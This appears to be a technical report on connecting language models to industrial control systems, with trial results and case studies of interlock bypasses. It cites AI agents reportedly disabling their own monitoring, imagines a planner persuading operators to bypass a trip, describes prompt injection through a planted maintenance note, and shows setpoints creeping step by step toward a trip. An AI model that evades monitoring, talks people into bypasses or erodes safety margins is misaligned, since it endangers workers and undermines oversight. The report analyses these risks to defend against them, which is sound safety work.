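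González-Potes and colleagues tested the language model mainly by comparing numbers in a sample of its answers with the plant's records. The median error was below 3%, which is probably good enough for noticing a worn pump. On the tank, however, a 3% error at 88 °C would be 2.6 degrees, more than a third of the distance between the alarm and the trip. The researchers have not yet checked the thousands of other answers the model gave during the six months.

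In the worst run, critical alerts typically came about 35 seconds after the trouble began, because the program waits to see whether a deviation lasts. That delay is fine for a cleaning cycle, but it would use up about an eighth of the time between the tank's alarm and its trip. During the final rinse of the same run, the label changed about ten times a minute, and the researchers suggest smoothing it so that operators aren't overwhelmed.

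The paper defends its choice of three contrasting runs on the grounds that 100 trouble-free runs would show nothing about the system's ability to diagnose a problem. That is fair, but three hand-picked runs cannot show how often the system misses a problem or raises a false alarm. The plant cleans its equipment one to three times a day, which would be at least 180 runs in six months, so even the 24 runs are a small part of the total.

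The trial also didn't show whether the warnings predicted real breakdowns, or whether operators made better decisions with the model than with their usual screens. The researchers plan to compare the warnings with maintenance records and to run controlled tests with operators. So far, they have shown that a plant can add a language model to old equipment without reprogramming the equipment, and that operators can get answers about live data within a few seconds.

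### Talking to a spray-coating machine

In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues let a model change the equipment's settings. An operator makes a request in ordinary language, and the model chooses one of three functions: read a value, write a value, or adjust a value by an amount or percentage. The function connects to the PLC through OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment. It also does the arithmetic, so the model doesn't have to calculate the new value when an operator asks for "10% less".

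The first test used a Siemens PLC with four values to change: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Each model received 50 typed commands, some of which changed all four values at once. GPT-5 mini carried out 49 correctly, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano 48 each, and two open-weight models 45 each.

The most common mistake, with nine cases, was calling the right function with the wrong value, usually by leaving out a minus sign. For example, GPT-5 increased the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In three cases a model ran a function twice, so one motor sped up by 40 instead of 20. GPT-5 nano took "drop motorspeed 5" to mean that the speed should be 5.

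If an operator asked to cut the tank's feed by 10% and the model raised it by 10%, the new value could easily stay within a fixed limit. The operator would have a good chance of catching the mistake if the screen showed the old and new values and waited for confirmation.

GPT-5 mini's only failure was asking the user to confirm what a command meant. The researchers counted this as an error because they were testing whether the model would carry out commands directly. In a plant, a question is often the best response to an ambiguous command, and a company that chose its model by this score would favour models that guess.

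Hofmann and colleagues then moved the system to a machine in which a robot arm sprays polymer onto bundles of wire. Speech-recognition software turned the operator's words into text, and a model with 8 billion parameters chose the functions. The model could change settings such as the speed, nozzle distance and spraying pressure. It could also start a ready-made sequence, such as wiping the nozzle, by writing its name into a variable that the PLC reads. The PLC then sent the matching job to the robot, so the model never steered the arm itself.

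That restriction is useful, but the researchers describe no approval step or safety check between the model and the PLC, though they mention both as possible additions. The machine stores a minimum and maximum for each setting, which the model can read, but the researchers do not say whether the PLC enforces these limits.

In one example, the operator asks the machine to start at a 20% higher speed. The software writes the new speed and the start command before the operator hears a spoken confirmation. If the software transcribed "15" as "50", the robot would already be moving too fast when the confirmation played. Hofmann and colleagues did not measure speech recognition accuracy, although they note that factories are often noisy.

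The researchers demonstrated a short sequence on the machine itself, coating the wire, cleaning the nozzle, then coating again with a higher speed and a greater length. They report no command count, error rate or running time for it. The 90–98% accuracy comes from the test with the Siemens PLC, which used different models and typed commands.

### Plans for a laboratory production line

In a University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) put more software between the model and the machinery. The equipment is a modular production system in a laboratory, where conveyors carry workpieces between stations. A digital twin, a software representation of the equipment, gives the model a text description of the equipment's current state and a list of functions the model can call.

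In *An Architecture for Integrating Large Language Models with Digital Twins*, Xia, Jazdi and Weyrich describe how a digital twin can present the plant's state to the model as a series of snapshots, a log of events, or a plan with the progress made so far. All three divide time into steps, so the model gets no information about what happens between updates. The twin limits the model to functions that exist, but the model can still choose one at the wrong moment.

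In one test, users gave the system 50 tasks in ordinary language, and the equipment successfully carried out 88% of the resulting plans. In another, models received a sequence of events from each of 100 scenarios and had to choose the next command, which the researchers compared with a reference answer. The published percentages imply that 68 scenarios were routine and 32 involved exceptions, such as a missing part or a failed sensor.

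| Model | Routine | Exceptions | Exceptions after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63% | 69% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 19% | 9% |

On the first two measures, GPT-4o made no mistakes in routine operation but got most of the exceptions wrong. An operator who had watched it for a month without a fault would have had good reason to trust it, so everyday performance is a poor basis for judging a planner.

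In one example Xia gives from the test, a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. Raters gave its reasoning three points out of five. Reversing might well clear a jam, but it could cause damage or injury if the conveyor had stopped because something or someone was caught in it.

Extra training on examples from the production system fixed nearly all the errors in four of the five models. Training raised Mixtral's score on routine events to 61% but halved its score on exceptions. There are no training examples for faults that nobody anticipated, and Xia recommends such training only when engineers can characterise the inputs the model will receive. Even a model that handled all 32 test exceptions correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 9% on exceptions, at 95% confidence.

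These models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better without extra training. People monitored the experiments continuously, and Xia did not assess the system in unsupervised, safety-critical use. Xia also thinks ordinary PLC rules are more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive tasks.

### What suppliers and plant owners have announced

Suppliers are offering AI systems more authority than the beverage plant gave its model, but they have published few measurements. The most ambitious example is from Borouge, a petrochemical company that worked with Honeywell at its site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), Borouge ran trials in 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations.

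In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, as a control-system platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) quotes a Honeywell executive saying that it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The same announcement describes the work at Ruwais as a proof of concept with "potential" for greater efficiency, which Borouge still plans to demonstrate further. Honeywell describes the technology as AI models and agents, which could mean a language model, a forecasting model or both.

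In pilots of a related tool called Operations Assistant, the software predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes in advance on average, according to ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais*. To judge that figure, an operator would need to know how many alarms the software missed and how many of its predicted alarms never occurred. The benefit also depends on the fault. If the tank's cooling fails, the temperature reaches the 88 °C alarm in a little over five minutes, so any longer warning would have to come before the failure. A few extra minutes hardly matter if the fault is a slowly fouling jacket.

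Other announcements concern products with less direct control over a process:

- Siemens launched an engineering agent in November 2026 that explains, checks and creates control logic for its PCS 7 control system.
- ControlRooms, a software company, introduced agents in September that look for unusual patterns across thousands of process variables and help staff find the cause, as Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* reports.
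- SUPCON (中控技术, 2026), a Chinese supplier, is promoting its model TPT as a step toward autonomous operation at Jingbo Petrochemical. TPT is a large model for time series, meaning sequences of measurements, rather than for language.

Buildings are a safer place to start than chemical plants, since a badly chosen air temperature is mostly a nuisance. Honeywell Technologies is piloting a platform called Forge Cognition at Nvidia's Voyager campus. Its agents can coordinate actions across a building's existing systems without waiting for a person, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the company's technology chief expects humans to run it for now.

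At the 2026 Hannover trade fair, Beckhoff, which makes industrial controllers, showed language models directly influencing the movements of real machines. In the exhibit, a robot played chess against visitors. According to Industry EMEA's *Natural language control reaches industrial motion systems*, the model interprets spoken instructions and generates parameters for planning the robot's path. The demonstration shows that a supplier can connect a language model to a robot's motion control, but a chess game puts few demands on the machine's safety functions.

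A plant owner could make such announcements much more useful by publishing which values the AI could write, how many changes it made, how many of those changes operators reversed, and how often the plant tripped before and during the trial. Some of this may be commercially sensitive, but none of it requires revealing how the model works.

### Two precedents without a language model

Plants had already given other kinds of AI control over real equipment. Neither of the two best-known cases used a language model.

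In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let an AI controller run part of a distillation process for 35 days. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It learned on a simulator, not on the plant, and then took over adjusting valves during the trial. Operators had been setting these valves by hand because conventional control could not balance the liquid level, the product quality and the use of waste heat. The plant later became part of ENEOS Materials, which adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

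The controller had a narrow task and worked with the plant's existing control system. Operators could presumably have gone back to setting the valves themselves, a better fallback than most new automation has.

Google automated the cooling of its data centres more gradually. In 2016, it reported that an AI system was recommending settings to the operators. Two years later, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best combination that satisfied safety constraints.

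Google's AI discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. It checked the remaining actions against limits operators had set, and the data centre's own control system checked them again before carrying them out. Conventional rules took over if the AI stopped working or broke a constraint, and operators could switch it off at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for reliability. Google still reported average savings of about 30% after several months.

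A language-model planner could work under nearly all of these restrictions. The confidence test would be the hardest to copy. Google's networks predicted a few measurable quantities, so engineers could compare the predictions with what happened five minutes later and learn when to distrust them. If a language model outputs a diagnosis with 90% confidence, engineers have no such record to check that figure against unless the plant builds one, and the faults that matter most are too rare for the plant to do so quickly.

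### How much a trouble-free trial proves

The trials give reasonable evidence that language models are useful in plants. People could question a running process in plain language, change a machine's settings without searching through menus, and give a production line tasks that nobody had programmed. The beverage plant benefited without giving the model write access. A company whose operators mainly need explanations has little reason to accept the added risk of letting the model send commands.

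There is very little evidence on rare failures. The 24 cleaning runs lasted at most about two hours each, or about 48 hours in total, with a model that couldn't send commands. Even the 35-day run at the chemical plant would be short for this purpose. If a controller makes no dangerous error in 35 days, an engineer can be 95% confident only that it makes fewer than about 31 a year. In the earlier risk calculation, one a year was barely tolerable for the tank, even with a working limit on the setpoints.

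The trials also provide little evidence of how interlocks perform when a language model causes the demand on them. The beverage plant's model had no way to cause one directly. Hofmann and colleagues scored whether the right values reached the PLC, and Xia's main figures cover completed tasks and matching commands. Neither measure would record a safety function stopping a bad command. If an interlock did stop one during a supplier's pilot, a press release probably wouldn't mention it.

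A company could learn faster by running a test than by waiting for such an event. It could fill the tank with water, so that no reaction is possible, and replace the trip sensor's signal with a simulated one. Engineers could then feed the planner false readings and misleading maintenance notes, apply even its worst setpoints, and check whether the feed valve closes each time the simulated temperature reaches 95 °C. A week of testing would place more demands on the trip than should occur in the tank's lifetime. It would show whether any of the planner's dangerous mistakes can stop the trip from working, but not how often the planner makes such mistakes in normal operation.

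## How interlocks get bypassed and how bypasses are controlled

Some bypasses are legitimate. Technicians have to block the output of the tank's trip for an hour or so while they test it, and some interlocks would prevent a plant from starting unless they were overridden. For example, a trip that stops a pump when its flow is too low would stop the pump as soon as it started, so designers bypass the trip for the first few seconds.

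Plants also lose interlock protection when they shouldn't, because someone forgets to remove an authorised override, staff defeat an interlock to save time, a designer leaves one out, or an attacker disables one. Real cases don't fit neatly into these four categories, and a case involving only a forgotten override is the hardest to find. The closest is one of the two bypasses behind a fatal explosion in West Virginia.

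### Two bypasses at Bayer CropScience

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in the town of Institute. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published the official account, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion*, in 2011.

The vessel held about 17,000 litres and destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by heating it. At around 135 °C, methomyl breaks down quickly and gives off heat. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with solvent, heat the solvent, and only then feed in the waste, so that each portion of methomyl broke down as it arrived. In a cold vessel, methomyl accumulates, and a later rise in temperature can make it all break down at once.

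Interlocks in the control system kept the feed valve shut until the liquid was circulating and hot enough and the pressure was low enough. But operators told CSB that the heater was too small to reach the required temperature. Some of them therefore bypassed the temperature interlock at start-up, opened the feed valve while the liquid was still about five degrees too cool, and let the reaction supply the rest of the heat. CSB chairman John Bresland testified to Congress that the practice was longstanding and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it.

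The 2008 start-up came after the vessel and the control system had both been replaced. This time the staff skipped the solvent and the heating. At about 4 a.m. they began feeding waste into a cold, nearly empty vessel, with the temperature interlock bypassed as usual. The control system's programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed, which looks more like an override left over from their work than a shortcut.

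A fault upstream had meanwhile raised the share of methomyl in the waste from the usual 22% to as much as 40%. By early evening, the vessel was about 30% full and some 70 degrees colder than it should have been. Then the temperature began to climb. When the high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., the operator suspected a blocked vent, a common problem, and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded at 10:33. One of the two died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours.

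The operators' habit of starting five degrees early was understandable, because it had apparently worked. But a bypass disables the temperature limit entirely, so an interlock that would have blocked feed at 130 °C could not block it even at 60 °C.

The bypasses also made the relief system ineffective, although nobody had altered it. Its designers had assumed that the interlocks would keep the vessel from containing more than 280 pounds (127 kg) of methomyl in a runaway, but that day it contained thousands of pounds. In a layer of protection analysis, the interlock and the relief system might have looked independent, but bypassing the interlock raised the relief system's PFD to nearly 1.

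In 2005, a Bayer team reviewed the hazards of the process. It assumed that the interlocks were always active and apparently didn't know about the heater. The team noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program and that the process had no separate safety instrumented system, but it did not recommend tightening access.

CSB concluded that the explosion resulted from departures from the written start-up procedure, including the bypasses, and that management did not strictly enforce its rules on interlocks. The board also blamed a lack of password control in the new system, although its report describes bypassing the safety interlocks as password-protected. Managers already knew about the bypassing, so a password would probably have made little difference, but a bigger heater would have removed the reason to bypass the interlocks.

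The CSB recommended that Bayer's hazard reviews examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards. For the tank, a review team would ask the night shift what they do when the trip interferes with their work, because diagrams don't show this.

### A shortcut with approval

Staff at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, asked permission before they bypassed a safeguard. The plant sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a gas that can explode once it makes up 2.6% of the air. Its concentration in the chamber during sterilisation was about 40%. According to CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006), a vacuum pump removed roughly 60% of the gas at the end of each cycle, and repeated washes with nitrogen or air removed most of the rest. Operators waited until then to open the door slightly, which let a ventilation duct carry the remaining traces to a burner.

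On 19 August 2004, technicians were testing a chamber after a fault, with no products inside. They were keen to return it to service and believed that the washes only removed gas that the products had absorbed, so they asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes. The supervisor agreed and told a technician the password.

About 50 pounds (23 kg) of ethylene oxide was still in the chamber. When the technician opened the door, the duct carried the gas to the burner's open flame, and the flame travelled back and blew the chamber apart. Flying glass cut four workers, and the damage disrupted the plant's operations for nine months. Three to seven people normally worked around the chambers, but by chance the area was empty at the time.

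The authorisation worked in one sense, because a supervisor with the right password approved the technician's request before anyone overrode the sequence. But both wrongly believed that an empty chamber did not need washing. CSB interviewed ten employees and found that only managers and senior engineers understood why it did. A 1997 training session had included a warning that the washes were always necessary, but it did not distinguish between full and empty chambers, and the company hired the supervisor after that session.

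The chamber had pressure sensors but no gas sensor, and the gas detectors outside it sounded too late, so no instrument could have shown them they were wrong before they opened the door. CSB later estimated that the gas concentration had been about 18%.

The company had also had warnings. In its first hazard review, in 1993, it considered the door opening with gas inside and recorded "no effect", because it expected the automatic controls to prevent harm. In 1997, an operator at a sister plant opened the wrong chamber and caused an explosion. The doors in Ontario could be opened in the middle of a cycle with a password, but company officials thought they could not, and so saw limited value in the lessons for that plant.

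CSB named two root causes: the plant's engineering controls did not keep an explosive mixture away from the burner, and employees did not understand the hazard. CSB's *Sterigenics Ethylene Oxide Explosion* includes a recommendation to train everyone whose password can change the cycle. CSB also suggested measuring the gas continuously and connecting the measurement to alarms or interlocks. An interlock would be the stronger remedy because it would keep the door shut whatever the supervisor believed.

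### Interlocks left out by the designers

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Two earlier models had used software mainly for convenience. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer removed many of the hardware interlocks and made software responsible for almost all of the machine's safety (Computing Cases, *System Safety*).

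Nobody bypassed an interlock in the strict sense, but the effect on patients was the same. The missing interlocks were also harder to detect than a bypass, because an alarm cannot signal the loss of a device that the machine never had. Users later found a similar software error in the older Therac-20, where independent hardware had kept it from harming anyone. The old interlocks may have looked unnecessary because they kept the software's errors from being noticed.

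Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so the standard account relies on documents that happened to be public. The remedy, however, is well documented. In 1987, after discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration and the machine's users, the manufacturer announced changes that included a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. Leveson and Turner call this an independent safety mechanism against both hardware failures and software errors.

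Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A plant could repeat the original mistake if it retired the tank's relay trip because a validator had rejected every bad setpoint for two years. It could also replace the relays with a safety PLC on the planner's network and still call the trip hardware.

### An attack on the safety system

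In 2017, intruders installed malware that security researchers named Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, formed the plant's safety instrumented system. The malware caused a fault that sent the controllers to their safe state. The plant shut down twice that summer, but nobody was hurt.

The fullest official account is an indictment that the US Justice Department unsealed in March 2022. It charges an employee of a Russian government research institute and alleges that the malware was meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations. The US Treasury had sanctioned the institute in October 2020.

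Fail-safe design prevented the worst only because the attackers made a mistake. It protects against equipment failures, and a successful change to the program need not look like one. Published accounts also agree that the controllers had a physical key switch to block program changes, and that someone had left it in the position that allows them. If the key had been in the other position, the attackers would have found it much harder to alter the program remotely.

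### What a bypass costs

While someone has the tank's trip bypassed, its PFD is 1. If staff bypass it for $h$ hours a year, the average is roughly

$$\mathrm{PFD_{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} + \frac{h}{8760}$$

where the first term is the trip's ordinary PFD of 0.005 and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The table shows what this does to the frequency with which a cooling failure bursts the tank, given one cooling failure in ten years and a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01. The company's target is 10⁻⁵ a year.

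| Time in bypass per year | Average PFD | Bursts per year from cooling failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 hours | 0.006 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 44 hours | 0.010 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 days | 0.087 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All year | 1 | 1 × 10⁻³ |

Bypassing an interlock for one shift of testing has little effect, but a bypass of less than two days uses up everything the target allows, and one that somebody forgets for a month exceeds the target almost ninefold.

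These averages assume that trouble is no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. At Bayer it was much more likely, because staff bypassed the interlocks at start-up, when the vessel was most likely to be cold. The bypass at Sterigenics came straight after a fault. A company that bypasses the tank's trip only during start-ups should therefore count the demands on the trip during start-ups, rather than average the bypass hours over the whole year.

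### How companies control bypasses

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, first calls for a safety system designed so that operators rarely need to bypass it while the plant is running. This measure best fits the case of Bayer's temperature interlock, where the problem began with a heater.

Where a bypass is unavoidable, somebody has to authorise it. Operators must learn how each bypass switch works, when they may use it and what hazard the interlock protects against. Training at Sterigenics did not cover the hazard. An approver there also needed independent evidence, such as a gas reading, because a second opinion based on the same wrong belief would not catch the error.

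Time limits would have helped with Bayer's circulation interlock, which stayed bypassed after the programmers had finished with it. The standard's clauses on operating and modifying safety systems don't specify a number of hours, so a company has to choose its own limit, and a calculation like the one above is a reasonable starting point. The company also has to decide what happens when the limit expires. If the trip switches back on automatically, it may shut the plant down in the middle of a repair. An alarm that requires a fresh approval avoids that shutdown, but people can keep renewing the bypass for months.

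The standard requires procedures to state what extra steps will protect the process while a function is bypassed. For the tank, the company could station a worker at the feed valve with an independent thermometer, no other duties and orders to close the valve at 90 °C. If that worker succeeded nine times in ten, a 30-day bypass would raise the average PFD to about 0.013 instead of 0.087. At Sterigenics, a portable gas detector held at the chamber's vent might have worked as a substitute. Bayer's procedure did include a rough substitute, laboratory samples of the vessel's contents, but the staff skipped those too.

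Everyone on shift also has to know when an interlock is bypassed. Under the standard, an alarm or a procedure must alert the operator to any bypass, and the bypass must not disable alarms or the manual shutdown. The same requirements apply to forcing an input. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors of offshore installations, lists overrides of safety systems among the information one shift must hand over to the next.

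The night shift at Bayer never told the day shift that it had started filling the vessel. The CSB thought a proper handover would most likely have prevented the explosion. A log of every bypass helps over a longer period, by showing which interlocks are bypassed repeatedly. If the same interlock is bypassed at every start-up, the plant has an equipment problem that discipline won't fix. Someone must be responsible for reading the log and have the budget to act on it.

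Physical key switches are the most direct defense against an attack like Triton. They also suit the Sterigenics case better than a password, because a supervisor can simply tell someone a password, whereas a key has to be brought to the cabinet and the keyholder can ask why it is needed. A key left in the lock gives no protection, so the control room should get an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position.

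Staff must remove bypasses before the hazard returns. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires them to restore every bypass and disabled alarm to normal, and to remove every forced value, after the commissioning checks on a safety system. Such a check should have found the bypass on Bayer's circulation interlock. Feeding the trip a simulated 95 °C and watching the valve close is stronger evidence that an interlock is back in service than reading a switch's position on a screen.

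Permanent changes go through management of change, a company's formal review before it alters equipment, software or procedures. For a safety system, the standard requires an analysis of how the change affects safety. Under that rule, the Therac-25's designers would have had to explain what would replace each interlock they removed. HSE's *Safety Management Systems Issues* (2006) tells inspectors to check that a site's management of change procedure covers its safety instrumented systems. HSE's offshore guide treats it as a serious concern if staff can change trip settings from the control system without such a review.

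Bayer had most of these measures on paper, including written procedures, a management-of-change programme and a hazard review, but its staff worked around them because the plant was hard to start otherwise. Any company that adds a planner will rely on equally busy people to apply the same kind of measures.

### Access to overrides and control code

Koelemij's warning that an AI system must not be able to suppress or bypass a safety function is the easiest to act on. Using a key switch and having no write connection to the safety system address it almost completely, along with the other restrictions on what a planner may change. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases outside industrial plants in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

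A technician who is tired of fetching data by hand may still let the planner use a login with more than read access, much as the Sterigenics supervisor lent a password. The company can reduce this risk by giving the planner its own identity and having the safety system accept bypass requests only from the switch at the cabinet.

Control code is harder to protect because the safety system and the ordinary control system have different rules. If a coding assistant changes the safety system's logic, IEC 61511 calls for a full proof test afterwards, unless a review justifies a partial one. The rules for changing ordinary PLC code are less strict, but that code contains many useful interlocks, including the tank's rule against feeding while the agitator is stopped. Bayer's interlocks were also in the ordinary control system.

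A company could list those rules and test each one after every change to the program, whoever or whatever wrote it. It could also compare the program running on the PLC with the last approved copy every night and raise an alarm if they differ. This comparison would reveal an unauthorised change by a planner or an intruder, provided that neither can alter the approved copy. It would not reveal a flaw in the approved program, and the tests would not detect the loss of a rule that was never listed.

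### Persuasion and planted text

A planner with no access to the bypass switch can still persuade someone to use it. Misra and colleagues and CISA both warn that operators may trust a confident system over other evidence. At Sterigenics, a plausible argument from a colleague was enough to get an interlock bypassed. A planner could produce a better-written argument faster and send it to both the technician and the supervisor.

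Past records could make this worse. If Bayer had given a planner its history of start-ups, the planner would have found many in which operators bypassed the temperature interlock and the vessel then heated up normally. It might well have recommended the bypass as standard practice and cited those records as evidence.

The best available safeguard is to make the bypass depend on a measurement rather than an explanation. On the tank, the bypass switch could work only while the feed valve is closed, or only while the trip's other sensors all read below 85 °C. The person approving the bypass should also see the instrument readings before the planner's reasons, if they see those reasons at all. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because some bypasses are necessary when an instrument has failed, and then there may be no good measurement to rely on.

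Vyas and colleagues warn of prompt injection, a related danger. For example, an attacker might plant a note saying that the trip's sensor is faulty and that someone has already approved a bypass.

The company should keep approvals in a permit system where named people sign and the planner cannot create or alter permits. Text in a maintenance note then cannot authorise anything, however official it sounds. But the planner may still repeat the note's claim to the operator as a diagnosis. No published measure reliably stops a language model from following planted text, so people also have to check the sensor itself.

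### Small moves that no rule forbids

The gradual loss of margin that Koelemij describes is the hardest of these problems for existing measures to address, because it may involve no bypass at all. Suppose the tank's PLC accepts setpoints between 75 and 85 °C and changes of up to half a degree a day. To speed up the reaction, a planner can raise the setpoint from 80 to 85 °C in ten days, and the PLC will accept every step. If the cooling then fails, the temperature reaches the trip point in under seven minutes instead of ten.

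A limit on the total change in a setpoint is better than a limit on each step. The PLC could compare every setpoint with a fixed reference of 80 °C and, if the weekly average differs from it by more than two degrees, return the setpoint to the reference until an engineer approves the new value. The planner must not be able to change the reference.

A note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 supports a review like this. It says that changes to the control system, other equipment or operating conditions should prompt a check on whether the safety system will face different or more frequent demands. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a change. Few engineers would open a formal review for a half-degree setpoint change, and a planner might also recommend steps that don't involve setpoints, such as cleaning the cooling jacket a month later, lowering the priority of an alarm that sounds too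 often, and scheduling the trip's next test after a busy period. Maintenance, operations and engineering could each approve one of these for good reasons without hearing about the others.

Counting demands on the trip, as the standard also requires, gives a warning only after the margin has become small enough for disturbances to reach 95 °C. Someone with the authority to disconnect the planner could instead compare the whole tank with its safety study every month, checking the usual temperature, the state of the jacket, the alarm settings, the overdue tests and the hours in bypass against the designers' assumptions. Even this review would miss a margin that nobody measures, such as the amount of unreacted material in the tank.
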